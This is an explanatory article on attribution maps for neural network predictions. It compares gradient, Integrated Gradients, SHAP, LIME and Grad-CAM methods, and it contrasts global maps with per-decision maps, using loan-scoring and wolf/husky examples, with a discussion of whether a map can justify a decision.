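# Single Global and Per-Decision Attribution Maps in Explanations of Neural Network Predictions

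## Attribution maps and what it means to justify a decision

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output of a predictive model, typically a neural network. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a table. The scores for a photograph form a heatmap that is brightest where the pixels contributed most, while those for a table are usually a short list of positive and negative numbers.

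Developers use these maps to find faults in models, and institutions use them to explain their models' decisions to the people affected. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes the usual practice in fields such as credit scoring, where an auditor checks that the chosen model is accurate and then reports its attribution scores as the explanation of the decision. Whether one map can serve as that explanation depends on how many decisions it covers and on what counts as justifying a decision.

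### A photograph and a loan application

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. It computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually work on the logits because a class can gain probability merely when the scores of other classes fall, while its logit doesn't depend on those scores. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using logits to generate images typical of a class.

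In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 pictures to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When given a photograph of a husky standing in snow, the classifier labels it a wolf, and the map for that output highlights the snow.

For the loan, suppose a lender scores applicants with a simple linear model, in which income is in thousands and debt is a percentage of income:

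logit = 0.5 + 0.05 × income + 0.2 × years in job − 0.1 × debt

The lender approves anyone with a logit above zero. The average applicant scores 1.0. One applicant scores −1.6, a 17% probability of repayment, so the lender refuses the application. The last three columns below show different attribution maps of that refusal.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Gradient | Input times gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
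| Income | 40 | 50 | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Debt | 45 | 30 | −0.1 | −4.5 | −1.5 |

Income counts in the applicant's favour under one method and against them under another, but neither result is a mistake. The methods use different baselines, which are the reference inputs or sets of inputs they compare the decision against. Input times gradient in effect compares the applicant with someone who has zero income, zero years in the job and zero debt, while SHAP compares them with the average.

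Both columns are also complete, unlike the gradients alone. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output, or to its difference from the output at the baseline. The SHAP scores add up to −2.6, which is the output of −1.6 minus the average applicant's 1.0. The input-times-gradient scores add up to −2.1, which is the same output minus the all-zero applicant's 0.5.

### Six standard methods

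The gradient method extends the linear case to deep networks. In a linear model, the weight on a pixel gives its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so Simonyan and colleagues approximated it near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class logit with respect to each pixel. The map shows the size of those derivatives, which can be computed in one backward pass. It measures sensitivity, meaning how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

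Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the value of the input. Both this method and the plain gradient fail where the network's output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the derivative at x = 2 is zero, so both methods give the only input no credit.

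Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the derivatives along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. The scores are always complete, meaning that they add up to the change in output. For images, the usual baseline is a black image, for which the network's output is close to zero, so one can read the map as dividing up the output itself.

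Completeness does not determine a unique map, even within one method. The same output can be compared with different baselines, and each comparison can have a different correct map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each input. From (1, 0), it assigns the full 1 to x₂, because only x₂ has changed.

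SHAP comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players who join a game one at a time. Before anyone joins, the best guess at the output is its average over the data. Each time an input joins, its value becomes known and the expected output shifts. An input's SHAP score is its average shift over all possible orders of joining:

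φᵢ = average over orders of ( E[f | S and i] − E[f | S] )

where S is the set of inputs that joined before i. For a linear model with independent inputs this reduces to the weight times the input's distance from its average, which is how the last column of the loan table came about. The exact calculation runs through every subset of the inputs, so in practice software relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores satisfy completeness together with two other conditions, but the proof takes as given a way of representing an "absent" input. Sarpong and Commey point out that there are several, and that they give different scores when inputs are correlated.

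LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the model. For an image it works like this. The program cuts the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the model's output for each altered picture. It then fits a small linear model g to those outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )²

where the weight π(z) shrinks as the altered picture z gets further from the original. The coefficients of g are the map. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee completeness.

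Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, the standard design for images through the 2010s. The last convolutional layer of such a network outputs a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ, often 14 by 14, each responding to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each grid a weight αₖ, the average derivative of the class logit over that grid, and combine them:

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ )

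The ReLU discards evidence against the class. The result is a blurry heatmap with positive scores only, and it is not complete.

### From one map per model to several per decision

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model, a baseline and an example and returns attribution scores. The example makes the map local. A local, or per-decision, map applies to one input and one output, while a global map describes the model's behaviour over a population of inputs.

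In the loan table, the gradient column is both global and local because a linear model's weights are the same for every applicant. The other two columns change from one applicant to the next. A global map takes more work for nonlinear models. SAGE, which Sarpong and Commey include as a borderline case, applies the SHAP calculation to the model's error over a dataset, so each score gives an input's share of the model's predictive performance. An intermediate option is a separate map for each subgroup, such as one for first-time borrowers and one for everybody else. It is risky to use a map at one level to draw conclusions about another, because, as Ribeiro and colleagues warned, an input that matters globally may not matter in a particular decision, and vice versa.

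One decision can also have several maps. Each class has its own map. When Google's Inception network gave an image 32% for "electric guitar", 24% for "acoustic guitar" and 21% for "Labrador", Ribeiro and colleagues produced a different map for each. Different baselines can also yield different maps. A photograph may also contain several regions that would each, alone, keep the network nearly as confident as the whole picture does. The smallest such regions are called minimal sufficient explanations.

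*B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) presents an architecture whose output is f(x) = W(x)x, where the matrix W(x) depends on the input. This property is called dynamic linearity, and it produces per-decision maps because each input gets its own matrix. The paper describes the matrix as "a single linear transform that faithfully summarises the full model computations", which could be misread as one map for the whole model. "Single" here means that the network's many layers collapse into one transform for a given input. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the idea to graphs, more clearly calls it a "single input-dependent linear transform".

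### Describing, contrasting and defending

People expect an attribution map to do three different things, often without separating them: describe which inputs the model used, explain why it produced this output rather than another, and show that the decision was a good one.

A map succeeds as a description if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model did. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, though the maps contain no information about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think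 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge reads one next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) also warns that a map can look reasonable even when the model is unreliable or biased, and that lenders or employers could misuse it to defend decisions.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the two qualities separately. They showed 43 online workers maps of images containing two kinds of object and asked which object each map depicted. The workers answered correctly 61% of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with an older method. To test faithfulness, the researchers covered patches of 2,510 images and checked whether the patches that changed the network's score were the ones Grad-CAM had highlighted. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would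 be perfect agreement. This is a weak match, though better than the 0.168 to 0.220 that the earlier methods in the comparison reached. Covering patches is only a proxy for faithfulness, and there is still no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because different proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

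One response is to change the model. The six methods above are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes the map after training. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that a network may never have produced anything like an attribution, and that a post-hoc map of it would then be only a rationalization. They favour built-in explanations, which people can read directly from the model's computation because it was designed to be readable. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious. They hold that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other, and they cite attention weights, which researchers first accepted as readable explanations of language models and later doubted.

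A faithful map of the "wolf" logit is not enough to explain why the output was "wolf" and not "husky". The same pixels may raise both logits, and then only a comparison of the two explains the outcome. In an extreme case from a test with a different purpose, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, though the probability of that class was now practically zero. A clear map for a class is therefore no sign that the network chose that class. A heatmap also does not show how the model used the highlighted region. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes this limit as the difference between identifying an attribute and explaining its use. The highlighted patch under the husky could indicate snow or just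 a pale lower edge, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that their classifier responded to either.

Under the definition that *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts, a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a similar distinction between asking how a system arrived at a prediction and asking why we should believe the prediction is correct.

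A map can explain a decision well by showing that it was made for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the wolf-and-husky predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the maps, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study was small and the classifier was deliberately bad. The same students also answered both times, so a second look may explain part of the change.

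Selvaraju and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that nobody had sabotaged. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

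Some authors doubt that a fact about one decision could be enough to justify it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves the word "justification" for the use of a model across everyone it might affect, and puts the burden on developers and institutions to show that the model is reliable. Reliability depends on many decisions, so a map of one refusal could at most contribute to a justification in that sense. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) goes further and requires an account of which inputs influenced the outcome, why the standards behind it are just, how the person can have it corrected, and who approved and supervises it. LIME and SHAP can help with the inputs, but the paper adds that feature contributions are not automatically a legal or ethical justification.

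### From what the model used to why the decision was right

The reasoning that takes people from a map to a justification mostly goes unstated. Written out, it is short:

1. The map shows what the model relied on in this decision.
2. What the model relied on is its reason for the decision.
3. So the map justifies the decision.

The husky is a counterexample. Snow was, in an everyday sense, the classifier's reason for answering "wolf", but nothing justified the answer. The word "reason" has two senses here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), philosophers of action usually start by separating normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. An earlier entry with the same title gives the example of Galahad, who pursues a pointless activity that he wrongly believes will serve his indefensible ends. His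 beliefs and desires explain what he does but do not justify it. A classifier's reliance on snow is at most the counterpart of a motivating reason, and concluding that its answer is justified requires a normative one.

The argument is much stronger with the further premise that what the model relied on is a good ground for the decision. Debt at 45% of income may well be a good ground for refusing a loan, but the evidence for that would come from repayment records and lending law, which no attribution method uses. The map would only identify which grounds need defending, and even that assumes the decision has a single map. The refused applicant's income scored +2.0 by one method and −0.5 by another, and a lender who cites either figure also has to defend the comparison used to calculate it.

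## One map for the whole model

A lender could publish one set of scores showing how much income, years in job and debt count across all applicants, instead of explaining each refusal separately. Such global maps are common, especially in science. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes how researchers in many fields rank features by their average SHAP score and discard the lowest-ranked ones.

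A global map makes sense only if each feature means the same thing in every case. Income does, but the top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and fur in another. Most of the evidence on global maps therefore comes from tabular data and text.

### How global maps are made

The most common method computes a SHAP map for every case in a dataset, drops the minus signs and takes the average for each feature:

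importance of i = average over cases of |φᵢ|

In the loan model, suppose applicants typically differ from the average by 15 thousand in income, 3 years in the job and 10 points of debt. Multiplying these differences by the weights gives global scores of 0.75, 0.6 and 1.0, so debt ranks first. *φ-Table* (2025) points out that such scores are usually reported only as a ranking by size, without the direction of the effects or the uncertainty and stability of the scores.

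Averaging also requires choosing which cases count most. Suppose nine applicants each score 0.2 for income and 0.1 for debt, while a tenth scores 0 for income and 5 for debt. A plain average ranks debt first, 0.59 to 0.18. Converting each applicant's scores into shares of their total before averaging ranks income first, 0.6 to 0.4. *CAS* (2026), which explains the effects of interventions rather than predictions, defines one global score for typical importance in a case and another for share of the total effect.

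Permutation importance needs no per-decision maps. To measure the importance of income, an analyst shuffles the income column so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, then checks how much the model's errors grow. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

reliance = average loss with the feature shuffled / average loss with the original data

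A reliance of 2 means that shuffling a feature's values doubles the loss, a measure of error, and a reliance of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference. However, shuffling can create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that the results are misleading when the features are correlated and the model is flexible.

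SAGE, from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, starts with the model's average prediction, which uses no features, and reveals the features one at a time, as SHAP does. The value of a set of features S is the resulting improvement:

v(S) = average loss of the average prediction − average loss using only the features in S

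A feature's score is its average contribution to v over all orders in which the features can be revealed, and the scores add up to the model's total predictive power. Computing SHAP values of the loss for each case and averaging them gives the same scores.

Going through all the orders matters when features overlap. If two features carry the same information, a model retrained without one of them performs just as well, so removing one feature at a time makes both look unimportant. SAGE gives them equal credit. In its exact form, SAGE can also credit a feature the model never uses, if that feature correlates with one the model does use. Covert and colleagues think this may sometimes be desirable, but *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats it as violating a minimal requirement. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to know which features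 the model relied on.

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, selects a few per-decision maps instead of averaging them all. The user sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The program makes a LIME map for every case and gives each feature j a global importance

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

where Wᵢⱼ is the feature's score in case i. It then picks cases one by one, each time taking the case whose map adds the most importance in features that the earlier picks did not cover. This shortcut reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Users see maps of real decisions, but not how many other decisions each map resembles.

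### From the model to a single decision

The feature with the highest average attribution may not count most in a particular decision. Debt can matter most to a model overall without having decided a given refusal. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) built a dataset that shows how this can happen.

Their task has two classes, two features and two groups of cases. In one group, feature A lies between 0 and 1 for class 1 and between 1 and 2 for class 2, while feature B is random. In the other group, the two features are swapped. Each feature therefore decides the class in half the cases. A small neural network learned the task with 99% accuracy. The researchers made LIME maps for 2,000 test cases, converted the scores into shares and sorted the maps into two groups. The table shows the most central map of each group, with their weighted average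 added.

| | Cases | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that A decides | 953 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Cases that B decides | 1,047 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | 2,000 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

By design, a single feature separates the classes within each group. The average suggests that the network gives the two features roughly equal weight, which isn't true in any individual case.

In a second version, A was the useful feature in three-quarters of the cases. A scored 0.94 in 1,436 of the 2,000 cases and only 0.13 in the other 564, for an average of about 0.71. A matters most to this network, but B decides those 564 cases, so always naming A as the deciding feature would be wrong 28% of the time.

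Errors in the individual maps also carry over into the average. When the researchers repeated the balanced experiment with Integrated Gradients, they got 610 cases with A at 0.89 and 1,390 with B at 0.99, although the true split was even. A's average would then be 0.28 instead of 0.47. They report that the group sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline, and that the data offered no natural baseline.

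A global score could count cases instead of averaging amounts. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) describes a score that gives the share of cases in which the model needs the feature for a correct prediction, either alone or in combination with the others. This score is easy to interpret, since 0.75 means the model needs the feature in three quarters of the cases, but it doesn't identify the remaining quarter.

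*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) formalizes the difference between local and global relevance. The local relevance of a set of features is the probability that a random person who shares the applicant's values on those features would get the same decision. Global relevance is the average of local relevance over all applicants. Suppose a model refuses everyone below a certain income, who make up 10% of applicants. Among the rest, debt decides the outcome, with half approved and half refused at every income level. Income then has a local relevance of 1 for applicants below the threshold and 0.5 for everyone else, so its global relevance is only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

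Medical data contain many such cases. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares a bar chart of average SHAP scores from a model that predicts mortality with a plot of the same scores that has one dot per person. The dots show that some test results have little effect on the prediction for most people and a very large effect for a few. The paper concludes that features of low global importance can be "extremely important for specific individuals".

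A feature with a low global score may still matter to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features, with data that lie on a ring. The output depends on both features, yet the SHAP score of one is exactly zero at every data point. SHAP mixes feature values from different cases, so it also evaluates the function away from the ring, and the researchers chose the function's values there to make that feature's scores zero. They proved that if every column is shuffled before the scores are computed, a low average score does mean that removing the feature changes little.

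### When effects cancel out

Averages can also lose the direction of an effect. One example is f = x₁x₂, where each input is 1 or −1 and the four combinations are equally common. The average output is 0, and knowing only one input doesn't change the expected output. SHAP therefore splits the output equally between the two inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP for x₁ | SHAP for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
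| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Flipping either input reverses the output, but the signed scores average to zero, which wrongly suggests that neither input matters. The absolute scores average to 0.5, which shows that both matter, but not whether x₁ = 1 raised or lowered the output in a given case. No global score for x₁ could show this, because the direction depends on x₂.

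Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured this loss in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and trained two simple classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then switched off features one at a time in 100 sentences and measured how much the language model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" shifted. The table shows how well these shifts correlated with each sentence's own SHAP map and with the average map, counting only features active in the sentence.

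| | Own map | Average map |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect, linear classifier | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Size of effect, neural classifier | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction of effect, linear classifier | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Direction of effect, neural classifier | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The average map ranked features by the size of their effects at least as well as the sentences' own maps did, but it tended to get the direction of the effects wrong. The sentences' own maps were better on direction, though still weak, perhaps partly because the researchers used SHAP to explain the added classifiers but measured the effects in the language model itself.

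### The case for a global map: linear models

A single global map works best for a linear model, which applies the same weights to everyone. The lender can defend the loan model's weights once, as its lending policy, and anyone can check that the same rule applies to every applicant.

Linearity also removes some of the disagreement between methods, leaving only the baseline to choose. Xie and Al-Moubayed note that SHAP and Integrated Gradients give identical scores for their linear classifier, equal to the weight times the input's distance from the baseline.

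The contributions still differ from person to person. A second applicant has an income of 15, five years in the job and debt at 25%. The score is −0.25, so the lender refuses this application too.

| Input | Weight | First applicant's SHAP score | Second applicant's SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.05 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| Years in job | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Debt | −0.1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Debt has the highest average score in this model, and it contributed most to the refusal of the first application. The second was refused only because of low income, and debt counted in the applicant's favour. Telling the second applicant that "our model relies mainly on debt" would be true but misleading, which matters where the law entitles people to reasons for their own refusal.

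The weights and the averages are therefore different kinds of global map. Anyone who has the weights and a baseline can work out the map for any applicant. The averages of 0.75, 0.6 and 1.0 describe the population and can't be turned back into individual maps.

The same advantage extends to additive models, which replace each weight with a curve but still add up separate effects. It disappears when features interact, as in x₁x₂. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures the loss as how far a feature's effect in individual cases typically deviates from its average effect. This deviation is zero for an additive model and 1 for x₁x₂, which is as large as the output.

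### Global Attribution Mapping

If one average hides several patterns, an obvious remedy is to report several maps. Ibrahim and colleagues, most of whom worked at the bank Capital One, proposed a method for this called Global Attribution Mapping (GAM). It works as follows:

1. Make a per-decision map for every case, using any attribution method.
2. Normalise each map by dropping the signs and dividing by the total, so that the scores add up to 1.
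3. Measure the distance between every two maps by comparing how they rank the features.
4. Group the maps with K-medoids. This procedure starts with K random maps as centres and assigns every other map to the nearest one. It then makes the map with the smallest total distance to the rest of its group the new centre, and repeats.
5. Choose K. The suggested starting point is the value with the best silhouette score, which is high when maps lie close to their own group and far from the others.

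The output is K central maps (medoids) and the size and members of each group. With K = 1, there is one map for the whole model, and with K equal to the number of cases, each decision has its own map.

For step 3, the researchers offer two distances. The weighted Kendall distance adds up a penalty for each pair of features that the two maps rank in opposite orders:

distance = sum of wᵢwⱼ over all pairs i, j in opposite orders

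where wᵢ is feature i's score in one map times its score in the other. The weighted Spearman distance, which is faster to compute, adds up wᵢ times the squared difference in rank.

Under both distance measures, two maps that rank the features in the same order have a distance of zero, however different their scores. A case with A at 0.51 and B at 0.49 would therefore fit perfectly into a group whose central map has A at 0.93. The central map is a real map of one decision, but it may not fit the other members of its group. The weights can also put similar maps farther apart than dissimilar ones. By the Kendall formula, the nearly identical maps (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are about 20 times as far apart as the nearly opposite maps (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95).

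Dropping the signs can also give applicants with opposite scores the same map. The second loan applicant's scores of −1.75, 0 and 0.5 become 0.78, 0 and 0.22. An applicant with an income of 85, five years in the job and debt at 35% has scores of 1.75, 0 and −0.5, which become the same map. GAM must put the two applicants in the same group, even though the lender refuses one and approves the other.

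GAM has done well in simple tests. On a standard dataset of iris flowers, the silhouette score was 0.95 for three groups, against 0.65 for two and 0.78 for four. The three groups matched the network's predictions of the three species with one exception.

The results for mushrooms are harder to interpret because they differ between two versions of the paper. The researchers trained a network to recognise poisonous mushrooms from features such as odour and habitat, with about 99% accuracy. They then ran GAM on 1,000 cases, using maps from DeepLIFT, a method related to Integrated Gradients. In one version, the colour of the spore print is the most important feature for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest. In the version on the conference website, Ibrahim and colleagues report that odour comes first in all three groups, with a share of 28–29%, and that the two largest groups, which contain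 85% of the cases, have the same top features. In the version with the spore-print result, they mention that the rankings changed slightly with the baseline, which may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the groups are less reliable than either version alone would suggest.

Both versions check the mushroom maps against XGBoost, a separate model made of decision trees, and find similar top features. This is some evidence that the features predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, but weaker evidence that the network used them, because two equally accurate models can learn different interactions, as the researchers acknowledge.

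For the user studies, the researchers trained a network on home credit applications from FICO, a credit-scoring company, using seven real features and three columns of random noise. They showed 55 online workers a GAM chart without feature names and asked them to remove the three least important features. The workers chose the noise in 94% of cases. In another test, workers were asked to pick out the top five features in charts for two groups of applicants, with 97% success for one group and 92% for the other. When 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared GAM with SP-LIME, their answers split almost evenly between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference. These studies show that people can read the charts and that GAM gave the noise low scores, but they did not test whether a group's map explained the decision on any particular application.

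### Regional explanations

More recent methods also divide cases into groups, and some of them avoid GAM's problems. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) defines groups by the inputs, splitting the data step by step, as a decision tree does, until different explanation methods agree within each region. In one example, the model includes the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is 1 or −1. Over all the data, the average effect of x₁ is zero, but it is 3x₁ in the region where x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ where x₂ = −1. Explaining the regions separately preserves these signs, and a simple rule defines which cases belong to each region.

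*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) groups local linear models by their coefficients, which also have signs. For 157 cars, it fits a linear model of fuel economy around each car and finds three groups. It then repeats the fitting and grouping 100 times with small changes and builds the final groups from the cars that are repeatedly grouped together. This repetition is a useful safeguard, given how much GAM's groups can vary.

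*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) starts from LOCO, a global method that measures how much predictions worsen without a given feature. The paper's variant, R-LOCO, records this change for each case, groups cases with similar changes and averages within each group. The paper tests R-LOCO on artificial models that switch between two or more formulas, so the right features for each case are known. One model uses x₁ + x₂ when x₆ ≤ 0 and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ > 0. The table shows how many of the active features each method ranked at the top, leaving out features that control the switching, such as x₆.

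| Method | Linear formulas | Nonlinear formulas | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| LOCO (global) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP (per decision) | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME (per decision) | 53% | 43% | 44% |

Models made of separate regions suit a regional method. Still, SHAP and LIME did no better than a global map, even though they explain one case at a time. With the correct regions supplied, R-LOCO's results rose to 100%, 100% and 94%, so most of its errors came from grouping cases incorrectly. A group that mixes cases from different regions produces a biased map, and the bias grows with the share of cases that don't belong.

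Amoukou and Brunel also found a failure that applies to GAM. If the output is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, each feature has the same unsigned importance in both regions, so no grouping based on unsigned scores can separate the regions. Adding signed scores solves the problem.

### Finding shortcuts and faults

Global maps are most useful for questions about the model itself, such as whether it relies on a shortcut, a pattern that works in the training data but not in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It relied on words such as "Posting", header text that appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. The classifier scored 94.0% on the usual test data, against 88.6% for a version trained without many of these misleading words. On new web pages, the original scored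 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%.

The researchers showed online workers explanations of a few messages from each classifier and asked which classifier would work better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and they did better when SP-LIME picked the messages than when they were chosen at random. In another test, workers with no training in machine learning deleted words that looked irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifier was much more accurate on the new pages.

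Pixels don't line up across images, so images need a different approach, such as grouping whole heatmaps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that looking at individual heatmaps can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. It tests SpRAy, which links similar heatmaps and looks for clusters, on handwritten digits where half of the zeros are red. A network could recognise the red zeros by colour and the white ones by shape, and separate clusters can expose the two strategies.

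Brain scans are easier to compare than photographs because the same anatomy appears in roughly the same place in each one. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to such scans and averaged the heatmaps within each cluster. The shortcut comes from skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes the skull from the image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) instead divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution score and compares the rankings of several models with a statistical test over the whole dataset.

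Global maps can also reveal faults after a model goes into use. *Explainable AI for Trees* describes a simulated deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. Partway through, the researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but it was clear in a plot of the error's SHAP values for one of the rooms. The same kind of plot revealed a temporary, previously unnoticed fault in the hospital's electronic records.

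A global map can help check a model for bias by showing how much it relies on a characteristic such as race across everyone it scores. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. They couldn't inspect it, so they examined a range of models that predict its scores about equally well, since such models can differ in what they rely on. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This is evidence about the system as a whole, so race could still have had a large effect on a small number of defendants, and an average over all defendants could not identify them.

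## Whether a map for one decision is specific to that decision

A per-decision map avoids the averaging that makes global maps unreliable for individual cases, but it may not be specific to the decision it was made for. If the maps for "wolf" and "husky" look the same on a photograph, neither can explain why the classifier chose one over the other.

### The husky and the flute

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates the problem with two maps of the same photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Rudin's objection has two premises:

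1. If a map explains why the network chose "husky", it can't serve equally well as an explanation of "flute".
2. Maps for different classes are often nearly the same, because they tend to highlight edges.
3. So these maps don't explain the choice.

Rudin also criticises the habit of showing only the map for the correct class. A map that covers the husky makes both the method and the network look good, but the maps for all classes could be identical even if the network were always wrong.

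The first premise is reasonable for a map meant to explain a choice. It does not hold for a map that only describes what raised one class's score. A network may use the same fur and ears as evidence for both "husky" and "wolf", so faithful maps of those two classes should look alike. The second premise is empirical, and a single photograph can't show how often it is true.

### The difference between two class maps

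One reply is to map the difference between classes. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates pointwise maps, which address why the model made a prediction, from contrastive maps, which address why it chose class A over class B. The simplest contrastive map explains the margin between two logits:

margin = logit of A − logit of B

With gradients, input times gradient or Integrated Gradients, the map of the margin between classes A and B is the map for A minus the map for B. Suppose a classifier with only two classes gives a photograph of an animal in snow a 69% probability of "wolf". The scores below add up to the logits.

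| Region | Wolf | Husky | Wolf minus husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.7 | 0.8 |

The two class maps look similar because the animal dominates both. The difference between them shows that the snow determined the outcome and that the animal slightly favoured "husky".

There is also a mathematical reason to prefer differences. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. The probabilities don't change, because g cancels out:

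exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Each class's gradient map does change, by the gradient of g. In the example, if g added 5 to both logits because of the snow, the snow would score 6.5 for "wolf" and 5.5 for "husky" and dominate both maps. The last column and the prediction would stay the same. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered this way, so that its logits depend strongly on one corner of the last layer but its outputs stay the same.

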